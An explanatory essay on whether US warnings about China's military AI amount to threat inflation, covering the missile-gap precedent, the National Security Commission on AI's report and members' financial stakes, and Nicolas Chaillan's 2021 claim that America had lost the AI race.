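# China threat arguments in US military AI policy and the charge of threat inflation

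## What is the China threat argument, and when does a warning become threat inflation?

A China threat argument in American military AI policy is a claim that the United States must adopt a particular policy because of China's actual or expected strength in artificial intelligence. Since 2017, officials, technology executives and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body, have used such arguments to call for larger defence budgets, faster weapons buying, lighter regulation of AI companies and the rejection of limits on autonomous weapons. Critics reply that many of the warnings overstate what China can do, or come from people who profit when others believe them, and they usually call this threat inflation.

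The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. PLA writers divide military modernisation into overlapping stages. Mechanisation brought engines and armour, and informatisation brought sensors, networks and precision weapons. The next stage they expect, "intelligentized" warfare, would use AI to sift intelligence, steer uncrewed vehicles and speed up commanders' decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon, so the PLA did not yet claim to fight that way.

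American speakers often pair this aim with a civilian document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. The plan's goals were to match the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it concerns industry, research and education, though it also calls for civilian and military institutions to share technology. The plan is good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2017, but it doesn't show whether they would achieve it. Much of the later dispute is about speakers who treat the target as a forecast.

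### From a capability to a policy

A China threat argument starts with a claim about Chinese capability or intent, predicts a consequence for the United States, and proposes a remedy. Suppose a speaker argues that the PLA is putting AI into its targeting systems faster than the Pentagon is, that American forces would therefore lose a war over Taiwan, and that Congress should drop some testing requirement for military software. The claim fails if the speaker has mistaken a research paper or a parade exhibit for equipment in service. If the claim is true, the prediction may still fail, because the war would also depend on missile stocks, air bases and allies. Even if both hold, dropping the tests would not fix a lag caused by slow contracting or poor data, and it may send troops software that does not work. If the claim is false, other reasons may still support the remedy.

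Comparisons of the US and Chinese navies show how a true claim can support the wrong prediction, and why a warning is hard to assess without knowing which war it concerns. Grazier (2022), in *China Threat Inflation and America's Nonsensical Plans*, written for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), accepts that China has more warships, about 355 against 292. But the Chinese fleet displaces less than half the American tonnage and carries about 1,000 vertical missile launch cells against more than 9,000. Grazier infers that it would struggle far from home, and that China's forces are built mainly for defence. This is a fair answer to fears of a Chinese fleet off California, but a weaker one on Taiwan, which lies inside the zone those defences cover. Grazier also cites war games from 2022 in which American forces coming to Taiwan's aid lost more than 900 aircraft.

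### Definitions and tests

The political scientists Thrall and Cramer, in their edited volume *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern that goes "beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". A speaker who sincerely believes a warning can still be inflating the threat if the evidence doesn't support it. The definition is hard to apply to military AI because disinterested analysis is scarce in a secretive field where most experts work for the military, its contractors or its critics.

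Tests that are easier to apply come from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kaufmann wanted to tell inflation apart from the ordinary caution of analysts who lean towards the safe side, and offered four marks of it:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would consider plausible;
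- worst-case assertions across many factual issues that have little logical connection, a pattern that honest analysis would seldom produce;
- a double standard for intelligence, with easier terms for alarming reports;
- circular logic.

Kaufmann judged that the Bush administration's case met all four tests for threat inflation. The argument was circular because officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Only the first test needs a panel of neutral experts. Readers can apply the other three to the argument itself before anyone knows how the forecast will turn out, which makes those tests useful for judging claims about Chinese AI in 2030.

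Kaufmann also asked why open debate, the "marketplace of ideas", had failed to correct the error. He argued that the administration could reframe the issue, control the release of intelligence and draw on the authority of the presidency, while the press, independent experts and the opposition were too weak to check it. The shock of the September 11, 2001 attacks weakened debate further. Kaufmann saw all of these factors except the shock as lasting features of American politics, so he expected that similar failures could recur.

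### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The classic American case is the "missile gap", which predates Iraq. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy, in joint papers called National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how the numbers fell. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* reproduces the February 1960 forecasts in full, and its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) does the same for the correction of September 1961.

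| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | For |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 (possible) | mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 | mid-1961 |
| February 1960, majority | 350–450 | mid-1963 |
| February 1960, Air Force dissent | 640 | mid-1963 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |
| Actual | 4 | 1961 |

The last figure comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, who spoke on the panel transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. *Of myths and missiles*, by the space historian Dwayne Day, gives the same number. The lowest estimate in the range that every agency accepted in February 1960 was thirty-five times the actual number.

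A February 1961 briefing note, preserved in the CIA history, shows how the agencies came to overestimate the Soviet missile force. They could watch Soviet test flights and so knew the missile well, but their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. The analysts reasoned that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not show that there were none, so they based their estimates on what they thought the Soviets could build and would want. Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to field only a few of their cumbersome first model and wait for a better one. According to a Defense Department history, a working group reported in April 1960 that it could find only one operational launch site, but the official estimate did not fall sharply until satellite photographs and a Soviet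 informant provided better evidence in 1961.

Commentators in the public debate also made the mistake of comparing the missiles the Soviets *could* build with those the United States *planned* to build, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Pentagon did not begin to present estimates of what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960.

High estimates of Soviet forces supported the Air Force's case for more American bombers and missiles. They also allowed Democrats, including the presidential candidate John F. Kennedy, to accuse the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, benefited too, for a time. He boasted of missiles he did not have because he wanted Americans to believe in Soviet power.

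The main intelligence estimates were probably not threat inflation. The CIA consulted some forty outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, agencies recorded their dissents, and no well-informed group came close to the true figure. The Air Force's estimates are harder to defend. It still put Soviet strength at about 50 launchers in September 1961, after the other agencies had cut their estimates to 10–25, and Kaplan recalled Air Force briefings that presented a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia as a possible missile site. Kaplan also noted that a forecast of 500 Soviet bombers had preceded the forecast of 500 missiles. When the bombers failed to appear, analysts concluded that Moscow must be building missiles instead. They kept believing in a hostile plan after losing the evidence for it, which is close to Kaufmann's circular logic.

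### Four different charges

People who call a warning inflated may mean that the claim is false, that the proposed remedy does not follow from it, that the speaker has a stake in it, or that the warning does harm. Each charge needs its own evidence. Satellite photographs showed that the missile gap was false, but that left open what the United States should buy. It went on to build 1,000 ICBMs, although senior officials knew by the spring of 1961 that it was ahead. The historian Tim Naftali, on the same JFK Library panel, explained that the justification had shifted to a programme the Soviets might begin tomorrow. On the question of harm, Kaplan thought the American build-up might have spurred the Soviet one, but added that others believe Moscow would have built the missiles anyway.

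The best-known general critique of China warnings, *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (Swaine, 2022), makes all four charges. Writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, Swaine argues that US assessments often rest on distorted evidence or hyperbole, that a large American build-up is the wrong response, that institutional and financial interests bias the analysis, and that alarm weakens moderates in Beijing and makes war more likely. Swaine also cites research finding that people detect too many threats more often than too few, and that leaders tend to trust hawkish advisers over dovish ones. These findings make inflation likely in general but, as Swaine grants, do not prove it in any single instance. The paper covers Chinese military power as a whole, so it cannot settle whether a given statement about AI is true.

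*Are US threat assessments outpacing the military threats America actually faces?* (Cirincione, 2022) illustrates the charge about remedies. Joe Cirincione, a former staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, recalls a 1992 hearing, just after the Soviet collapse, at which military leaders unveiled a placard naming the new threat as "Uncertainty". An undefined threat could justify almost any weapon. Cirincione thinks China plays a similar role today, since every weapon in the arsenal is defended as a counter to it, but he accepts that China is a real challenge, mainly an economic and political one.

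### What a speaker's stake can show

People with a stake in the China threat argument are easy to find. In September 2020 Admiral Chris Grady, the head of US Fleet Forces, responded to a report of a new Chinese aircraft carrier by saying, "Good on 'em. It makes the argument that carriers are important." POGO's *Inflating China Threat to Balloon Pentagon Budget* (2021), an earlier article by Grazier, quotes the remark and goes further, attributing the surge of news about the Chinese military to pressure on the defence budget. The evidence for that is thin. Press mentions rose by 57 per cent in 2020, but China also fought deadly skirmishes with India in that period and had been building up its forces for years, and either would have produced headlines.

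A Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation offers a theory of why people's stakes in a policy matter even when nobody lies. It argues that an expansive foreign policy concentrates its benefits on a few groups and spreads its costs over everyone else. The groups that benefit organise and speak up, while hardly anyone else has enough at risk to answer them. The debate therefore contains too many warnings, although any one of them may be correct.

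The missile gap shows how people can discount the better estimate because its source has something to gain. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* recounts that in a later estimate from 1960, the Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that officials did not take the low figure very seriously, because the Army and Navy stood to lose money to an Air Force missile programme. The two services did have that motive, but their figure was much closer to the truth. The CIA also had an interest, since it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the armed services regarded as their own field, and it helped to correct the error.

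When someone has a stake in a claim, listeners have reason to check what evidence supports its figures, whether it compares like with like, and whether anyone with the opposite interest agrees. The same applies to critics, since POGO campaigns against Pentagon waste and the Quincy Institute exists to argue for restraint.

### When the worst case is a reasonable basis for planning

Defenders of the alarm of 1960 have a serious point, because Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin and acting as if he had missiles to spare. Naftali asked how a president without good intelligence could safely assume that Khrushchev was bluffing. Kennedy's answer was "I want us to err on the side of security."

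The argument weighs the expected loss from a threat against the cost of preparing for it. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it is real and the country has not prepared, and *C* the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 units justifies spending up to 10 units. Secrecy strengthens the case for preparing because it keeps *p* from falling to zero.

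The rule justifies spending, but it does not justify telling Congress that the threat is probable when *p* is one in ten. It also depends on an accurate estimate of *C*, which has to include whatever the rival does in response, a problem theorists call the security dilemma. Worst-case assumptions about missiles could eventually be checked, because satellites could photograph the launch sites. Satellites may not be able to do the same for autonomous drones, since a drone that can choose its own targets may look the same from orbit as one that cannot.

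Analysts who underestimate a rival typically have to keep revising their forecasts upward, treat a lack of evidence as a sign that nothing is there, and assume that the rival will not make sacrifices they would not make themselves. American intelligence made this mistake soon after the missile gap. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts in the 1960s failed to see what the Soviet leadership would give up to match American missiles, and they underestimated Soviet launchers by about as many as they had earlier overestimated them. A more recent example is the Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear stockpile. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade, but by 2023 its estimate had already passed 500.

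## What did the National Security Commission on AI warn, and did its members stand to gain?

Congress created the NSCAI in August 2018 through the annual defence authorisation act, the law that sets Pentagon policy. It asked the commission to recommend ways to advance AI for national security and to examine national competitiveness, how to keep a technological advantage, ethics, and the risks of military use. Rivalry with other countries was therefore part of the assignment before anyone had joined. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported that the commission initially had $10 million and 22 months to do its work. Congress later extended the work until October 2021.

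### Who sat on the commission

In his signing statement for the act, President Trump noted that members of Congress would appoint 12 of the 15 commissioners. The chair and senior minority member of each of six committees chose one commissioner, so the two parties had equal shares. The secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and open government, listed the members and their jobs as of December 2019.

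| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing companies | Safra Catz (Oracle), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Google) |
| Investment and consulting | Eric Schmidt (chair, former head of Google), Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners), Katharina McFarland (Cypress International) |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |
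| Former senior officials | Robert Work (vice chair, former deputy defence secretary), Mignon Clyburn (former communications regulator) |

Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore worked for companies that compete for government contracts and rent out computing power, which most AI needs in large amounts. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, when he became the commission's chair. These five, a third of the commissioners, had ties to four companies.

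### The warning and its hedges

NSCAI's commissioners approved their *Final Report* on March 1, 2021. They wrote in the executive summary that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake America as the leading AI power within ten years "if current trends do not change". Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, without listing the areas.

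The commissioners hedged their warnings. They wrote that the United States "retains advantages in critical areas", and that its forces "could" lose their technical edge within ten years if they adopted AI too slowly. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commissioners thought America could compete without ending joint research with China or cutting off all technology trade. On chips, Schmidt and Work did not want to "overstate the precariousness of our position", though they pointed out that one plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones.

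The sentence about might, talent and ambition describes what China could do and what it wants. American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s were also based on capability and intent, and they were far too high. The commission's warning was plausible in 2021, but it is almost impossible to refute because it applies only if current trends continue. If China has not overtaken the United States by 2031, the commissioners can say that the United States heeded them, and their critics can say that the danger never existed.

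The commission's hedges were soon dropped in Congress. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), prepared for a joint House hearing on March 12, repeated the executive summary almost word for word. At the hearing, Representative Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on one of the two subcommittees, said the commission had concluded that China "will achieve superiority over the U.S. within the next decade" unless America solved its organisational and investment problems by 2025 (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The commissioners had written only that China had the means to do so. They had set 2025 as a target for making the Pentagon ready to use AI, but Stefanik presented it as the deadline for preventing Chinese superiority.

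### What the commission asked for

The commission's largest specific request was for civilian research. It wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies $2 billion in 2022 and $62 billion over the five years. For the Pentagon it wanted at least $8 billion a year in research and development, as Defense One (2021) reported. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, put the whole federal government's spending on AI research in 2021 at an estimated $6 billion, less than the commission wanted for the Pentagon alone. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, also gives the Biden administration's request for civilian AI research in 2022 as $1.7 billion, close to the $2 billion implied by the commission's schedule.

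Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they sought for federal AI research "a modest down payment". That figure is the sum of the $32 billion and the $8 billion, although they did not break it down. They asked for perhaps $35 billion more to revive American chip manufacturing, and envisioned "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years". They cited the interstate highway system as a precedent. Congress committed $10 billion to it in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

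The commissioners did not derive these sums from an estimate of China's spending in either the letter or the executive summary. Their warning gave Congress a reason to spend more on AI, but no way to judge whether $10 billion, or even $100 billion, would be enough.

The commissioners' other proposals, which would cost far less, included a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, an academy to train digital experts for government, more visas for skilled immigrants, and export controls to help keep American chips two generations ahead of China's. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

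### What Congress and the White House did

Congress began acting before the final report appeared. Representative James Langevin told the March hearing that the commission's early recommendations had produced 13 provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2021, most of them about recruiting and training people. The final report contained more than 100 further recommendations, over 50 of which fell to the armed services committees. The commissioners explained in the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* that they had supplied draft bills and executive orders to speed up action. In September 2021 the commission announced on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some already law.

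Schmidt later claimed that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and that a parallel team had a similar effect on secret spending. The sums that can easily be traced are much smaller. For example, the Senate's version of the defence act for 2023 added $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

The commission's influence on the biggest measures is harder to isolate. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, and the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Both followed the commission's advice. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, an investigation based on meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other public documents, credits Schmidt and his proxies with a major part in shaping the chips law. *Eric Schmidt Pushed the CHIPS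 Act, Now Stands to Benefit from It* (2023), the announcement by Campaign for Accountability, the watchdog group that runs the project, adds that Schmidt's investments were well placed to profit. But a chip shortage had already hit American carmakers, and on the day the commissioners approved their report, VentureBeat reported that President Biden had pledged money to address it. Congress would probably have subsidised chip factories without the commission, though perhaps later or less generously.

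Lynch, who chaired the other subcommittee at the hearing, co-sponsored a bill to found the digital academy, but the bill did not become law. The nuclear recommendation succeeded later, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

People also carried the commission's ideas into government. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 to coordinate policy on technology and national security. Many of the commission's staff had come from government, and *Letter from the Executive Director*, by Bajraktari, thanks federal departments for lending civilian and military personnel. Schmidt also had a route into the White House outside the commission. Winters recounts *Politico*'s finding that Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, had indirectly paid the salaries of people working in the White House science office.

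### What Schmidt owned, and what he had to disclose

The commissioners were special government employees, temporary advisers who may keep their outside jobs. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) explained in a letter to the defence secretary that such advisers must report their finances to the government and withdraw in writing from "particular matters" that could affect their holdings. Anyone who breaks the conflict-of-interest law risks up to five years in prison. Schmidt filed a 38-page disclosure form, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, according to Winters, but the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for a copy.

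Federal ethics regulations apply the phrase "particular matters" to things like a contract or a rule for one industry, and generally not to broad policy that affects a large and varied group. A chair with big AI investments could therefore help write advice on national AI spending without breaking the law.

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had helped shape AI legislation without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. One was Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. He had told the government about Beacon, but nobody had publicly connected it with his work on the commission. A week later the technology site Protocol reported that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed several that won federal contracts, including some contracts awarded while he was chair.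 Duality Technologies, for instance, won work from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Rebellion Defense is the most troubling case because it builds AI for the military, and its business depended directly on the Pentagon buying more of what the commission recommended. Warren, citing Protocol, wrote that the Air Force had selected the company for up to $950 million in contracts. That figure overstates the gain, because the Air Force gave dozens of companies the right to compete for orders up to the same ceiling. Beacon is a weaker example because it makes commercial freight software, which has little to do with the Pentagon's AI budget.

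Warren wrote that Schmidt had a clear conflict of interest, and that his investments and the lack of public disclosure created the appearance of "influence-peddling and profiteering". She mainly suspected the Pentagon of breaking rules, because she thought it might have failed to enforce its own requirements. She asked whether it had granted Schmidt any waivers or told him to sell any investments.

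In April 2024, Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reported that Schmidt's family foundation had also put almost $17 million into a fund that channels money to the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital. The foundation did so in 2019, while Schmidt chaired the commission. Hillhouse had backed Yitu, whose facial recognition software Chinese police use. In 2021, the commissioners described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in a passage on the challenges the West faced.

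The project also obtained emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director replied that the staff would be happy to help. If they did so during working hours, they may have broken the rule against using government time for private purposes.

These findings suggest that Schmidt was inconsistent and perhaps that he failed to comply with the rules, but they don't fit well with the theory that he raised the alarm for profit. An investor in Chinese AI would expect to lose money if Washington treated Chinese AI as an enemy. Any gain would also have gone to the foundation, which cannot pay it out to him as profit. On the same trip, according to a summary from Tsinghua University, Schmidt told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister that America should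 treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. His American investments are much better evidence that he had a stake in the commission's advice.

### The companies' stake

The cloud companies had an interest in the commission's work regardless of anyone's private investments. Executives on the commission could make recommendations affecting their own businesses, according to a separate VentureBeat article on its work. When the commissioners met to approve the report, Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud division, urged Congress to act on it and spoke of "meaningful urgency". In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. All four were among the companies that agreed in 2026 to deploy their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

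That sequence shows that the companies' executives were advising a customer, but not that the commission won the companies the work. They were the country's leading cloud suppliers and would have been strong candidates anyway. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had been fighting over an earlier Pentagon cloud contract while the commission sat.

### EPIC's lawsuit

In its first year, the commission held dozens of full and working-group meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. In February and September 2019, EPIC asked for the commission's records and for notice of its meetings, then sued. According to Lawfare's summary of the complaint, EPIC argued that public access was especially important because outside oversight of AI in national security is limited.

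Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure but ruled in December 2019 that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release existing records on request. The commission then argued that it could not also fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce meetings and open them to the public. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) held that both laws applied. The parties settled in July 2021, as EPIC (2021) announced.

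The commissioners said in their preface that they were committed to transparency, and cited five public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released material. Both figures are creditable, but they resulted in large part from a court order that the commission had resisted. The records also give some indication of how the China argument entered the commission's work. Winters writes that one outside presentation framed American AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States lagged in adopting AI. An internal report called the consequences of Chinese surveillance "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. Neither document proves that the commissioners reached their conclusions in advance.

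### The commission's defence

A spokesperson for Schmidt told CNBC that he had followed all the rules. No public finding contradicts that, but the disclosure form is still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether he withdrew from everything he should have.

Defenders also argue that expertise in advanced AI is hard to find outside the industry. Schmidt said in a 2023 television interview about regulation that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). The commission's own membership is evidence against this, since Chien, Ford, Griffiths, Mark and Matheny all came from universities or research institutes. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, because few academics in 2019 had run computing systems on the scale of Amazon's or Google's, and a commission without anyone who had would have known less about what the Pentagon could realistically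 buy.

The best reply is that all 15 commissioners endorsed the report and its view of China, including appointees of both parties and members with no comparable investments. But some of the members without such investments came from institutions that had an interest in AI spending. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory and SRI International depend heavily on government research money, which the commissioners wanted to multiply, and In-Q-Tel invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. These interests are much weaker than a personal stake in a military contractor, but they mean that few commissioners would lose anything if the government spent more on AI.

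Schmidt said he gave the warning because he believed what China said about its aims. In The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022), he pointed to Beijing's goal of dominating AI, quantum computing and robotics and to its existing lead in some new technologies. He may well have believed this, and if so, there is less need to explain the warning by a profit motive.

### What would a different commission have recommended?

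The commission's industry members probably had little effect on the warning itself. Congress had built international competition into the mandate, and people with no ties to the big technology companies accepted the conclusion. The nuclear pledge and the training academy also seem independent of company interests, and the chip shortage would have given any commission a reason to support domestic factories.

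Some commissioners' business interests may have influenced the form of the research spending they recommended. The commission proposed a national research infrastructure that would give scientists access to cloud computing, data and test beds. Schmidt and Work presented it as a way to stop a few big companies from monopolising the field, and it could help universities that cannot afford such equipment. It could also send public money to the cloud companies whose executives sat on the commission. Members without that interest might have given more weight to publicly owned supercomputers. The same concern applies to the recommendation that the government strengthen American companies by "creating markets for AI".

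Industry influence is most likely in what the commissioners left out of their recommendations. They worked by consensus, so a single member could not easily insert a favour for one company, but several members could keep out a proposal that threatened them all. EPIC had urged the commission to ask Congress for binding limits on the use of AI. The commissioners instead recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor, stronger privacy oversight and a task force to consider legal restrictions. Those are real safeguards, and defence officials who wanted faster adoption may also have preferred them to binding limits. A commission with fewer executives and more members from civil rights groups would probably have proposed at least some firm prohibitions.

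### The Special Competitive Studies Project

In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Work and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director. According to a biography of Schmidt in the records of the U.S. Congress (2023), its purpose is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI and other technologies reshape security, the economy and society. The project hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, by the Tech Transparency Project's count. It was modelled on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, a Cold War programme that Bajraktari said had appealed to Schmidt and Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, because of its "focus on a competitor".

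The new group soon took positions on regulation as well as spending. Winters cites an early blog post in which it attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO", the fear of missing out, and "virtue signaling". The group also hosted people it hoped to influence at its AI+ Expo in Washington in June 2025, where Goldman (2025) found technology executives, uniformed Army officers and politicians among stalls and panels on future warfare and the "AI innovation race". Fortune (2025) credited Schmidt with a big part in bringing Silicon Valley and Washington together that week.

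Schmidt's family foundation pays for the project and runs it as one of its programmes. The same foundation invested in the Hillhouse fund, and its most recent tax filing in 2024 still showed a holding of more than $16 million. As a private body, the project has no congressional appointees or official authority. It does not have to open its meetings or release its records, so the access that EPIC won in court ended with the commission.

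## Had the United States "already lost" to China in 2021?

Seven months after the NSCAI warned that China could overtake America in AI within a decade, former Pentagon official Nicolas Chaillan seemed to announce that the United States had already lost. Chaillan, a French-born software entrepreneur, joined the Defense Department in August 2018 on a contract meant for outside experts, according to FedScoop. In May 2019 he became the Air Force's first chief software officer. He pushed the service to write software as technology companies do, in small, frequent releases with built-in security checks, instead of in deliveries years apart.

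### The resignation letter

Chaillan announced his resignation on LinkedIn on September 2, 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the letter at length, and nearly all of it concerns the Pentagon. He finally decided to leave over Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Joint Staff had asked him to deliver a first working version within four months, then told him there was no money for it in 2022. Johnson, a reporter for the trade site MeriTalk, puts the shortfall at $20 million, which Chaillan called "a rounding error for the Department".

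He also complained that majors and lieutenant colonels with no computing experience were running systems for millions of users, and that the Pentagon's 100,000 software developers had almost no shared code repositories. In a memo quoted in FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* (2021), he wrote that his own office had no funding and no authorised staff post.

The magazine quotes only one passage about China. Chaillan wrote that in twenty years American children would have "no chance competing" against a country with so many more people, so the United States would have to win by being smarter and more efficient. He did not mention any Chinese weapon, programme or AI system in that passage.

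### The interview and the correction

In October the *Financial Times* published Chaillan's first interview since leaving. Its headline, as reproduced by Futurism, was "US has already lost AI fight to China, says ex-Pentagon software chief". Other outlets repeated the claim within a day or so. Faulconbridge, reporting for Reuters, wrote in his own words that the United States had "already lost", and a longer version in the Taipei Times (2021) opened with the claim that China had "won". The headline of DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) also left out the word "software" from Chaillan's role.

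Chaillan responded on LinkedIn within days. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) prints the longest version of his post.

| | *Financial Times* interview | LinkedIn correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "it's already a done deal; it is already over in my opinion" | "I never said we lost" |
| Condition | None in the quoted words | "if we don't wake up NOW" |
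| When America would have no chance | In 15 to 20 years | In 15 years |
| Position in 2021 | Some government cyber defences at "kindergarten level" | China "leading in AI and Cyber NOW" |

Chaillan was right that the word "lost" came from the headline, but saying that a contest is "already over", with no chance left for one side, means that side has lost. Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* reports that he claimed to have been misquoted. In his post, however, he did not dispute any of the quoted sentences, but added a condition and no longer described the outcome as final.

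The conditional version is probably closer to what he believed. His September letter had already offered a way to win, and on October 11 he told The Washington Times (2021) that "we have not lost the war but we need to wake up". He may have spoken loosely to the *Financial Times*, or the newspaper may have left out a qualification.

The correction was stronger than the NSCAI's warning in one respect, because Chaillan insisted that China was already ahead, "Not in 10 years as some reports mention". He also mocked 750-page government reports (the NSCAI's was 752 pages) for giving officials more time than they had.

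### What he knew and what he inferred

Chaillan based his account of Pentagon software on three years of working there, and he gave specific details that his superiors could have denied, including a cancelled budget line, a missing staff post and inexperienced managers. Others had made the same general complaint. General John Hyten said in 2017 that the country had "lost the ability to go fast", according to The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*. Chaillan also had a stake in the dispute, because he wanted the other services to use platforms he had helped build. His claim that he could have fixed the department's computing in six months is a guess about his own abilities.

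His evidence on China was much weaker. He told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies had to work with Beijing and were investing massively in AI without regard to ethics, while Google was reluctant to help the Pentagon. Those would be reasons to expect Chinese progress, but they do not measure it. In an edited interview for American Thought Leaders, *US Has Fallen Behind in the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2021), the host Jan Jekielek asked him why he was so sure that China was ahead. Chaillan answered that American companies should work more closely with the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon's buyers were not required to train in modern software methods.

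In the same interview, he illustrated the military power of AI with a contest in which a computer pilot beat a human pilot every time. DARPA had run the contest in a simulator. He also said that all the chips America bought were made in China, although the most advanced ones came overwhelmingly from Taiwan.

Chaillan told The Washington Times that critics in the technology industry "don't see the classified stuff we see". He may have seen alarming intelligence, but his job was to improve American software, and outsiders cannot assess evidence he did not describe. He also gave no source for his suggestion that 50 to 60 per cent of the Pentagon's AI money went on ethics. The department requested roughly $800 million for AI in 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, so that share would have been $400 million or more.

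### How officials and experts responded

The Air Force declined to comment on the resignation letter when Air Force Times (2021) asked in September. After the resignation, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall invited Chaillan to talk. A spokesperson told The Washington Times (2021) that Kendall had thanked Chaillan and discussed his recommendations for software development, and that the two had left open the possibility of further discussions. Chaillan said he had also agreed to serve as an unpaid consultant. The invitation suggests that Kendall took the complaints about software seriously, but the spokesperson's account of the meeting does not cover whether China was ahead.

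Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, rejected Chaillan's claim that the United States had already lost in Breaking Defense's *'Absolutely Not True'* (2021). Iyer argued that America had the best AI technology, counting its companies and intelligence agencies, and that it could share information with allies while the Chinese were "operating in a vacuum". He granted that China was good at using AI to control people. Chaillan called Iyer incompetent and demanded his resignation.

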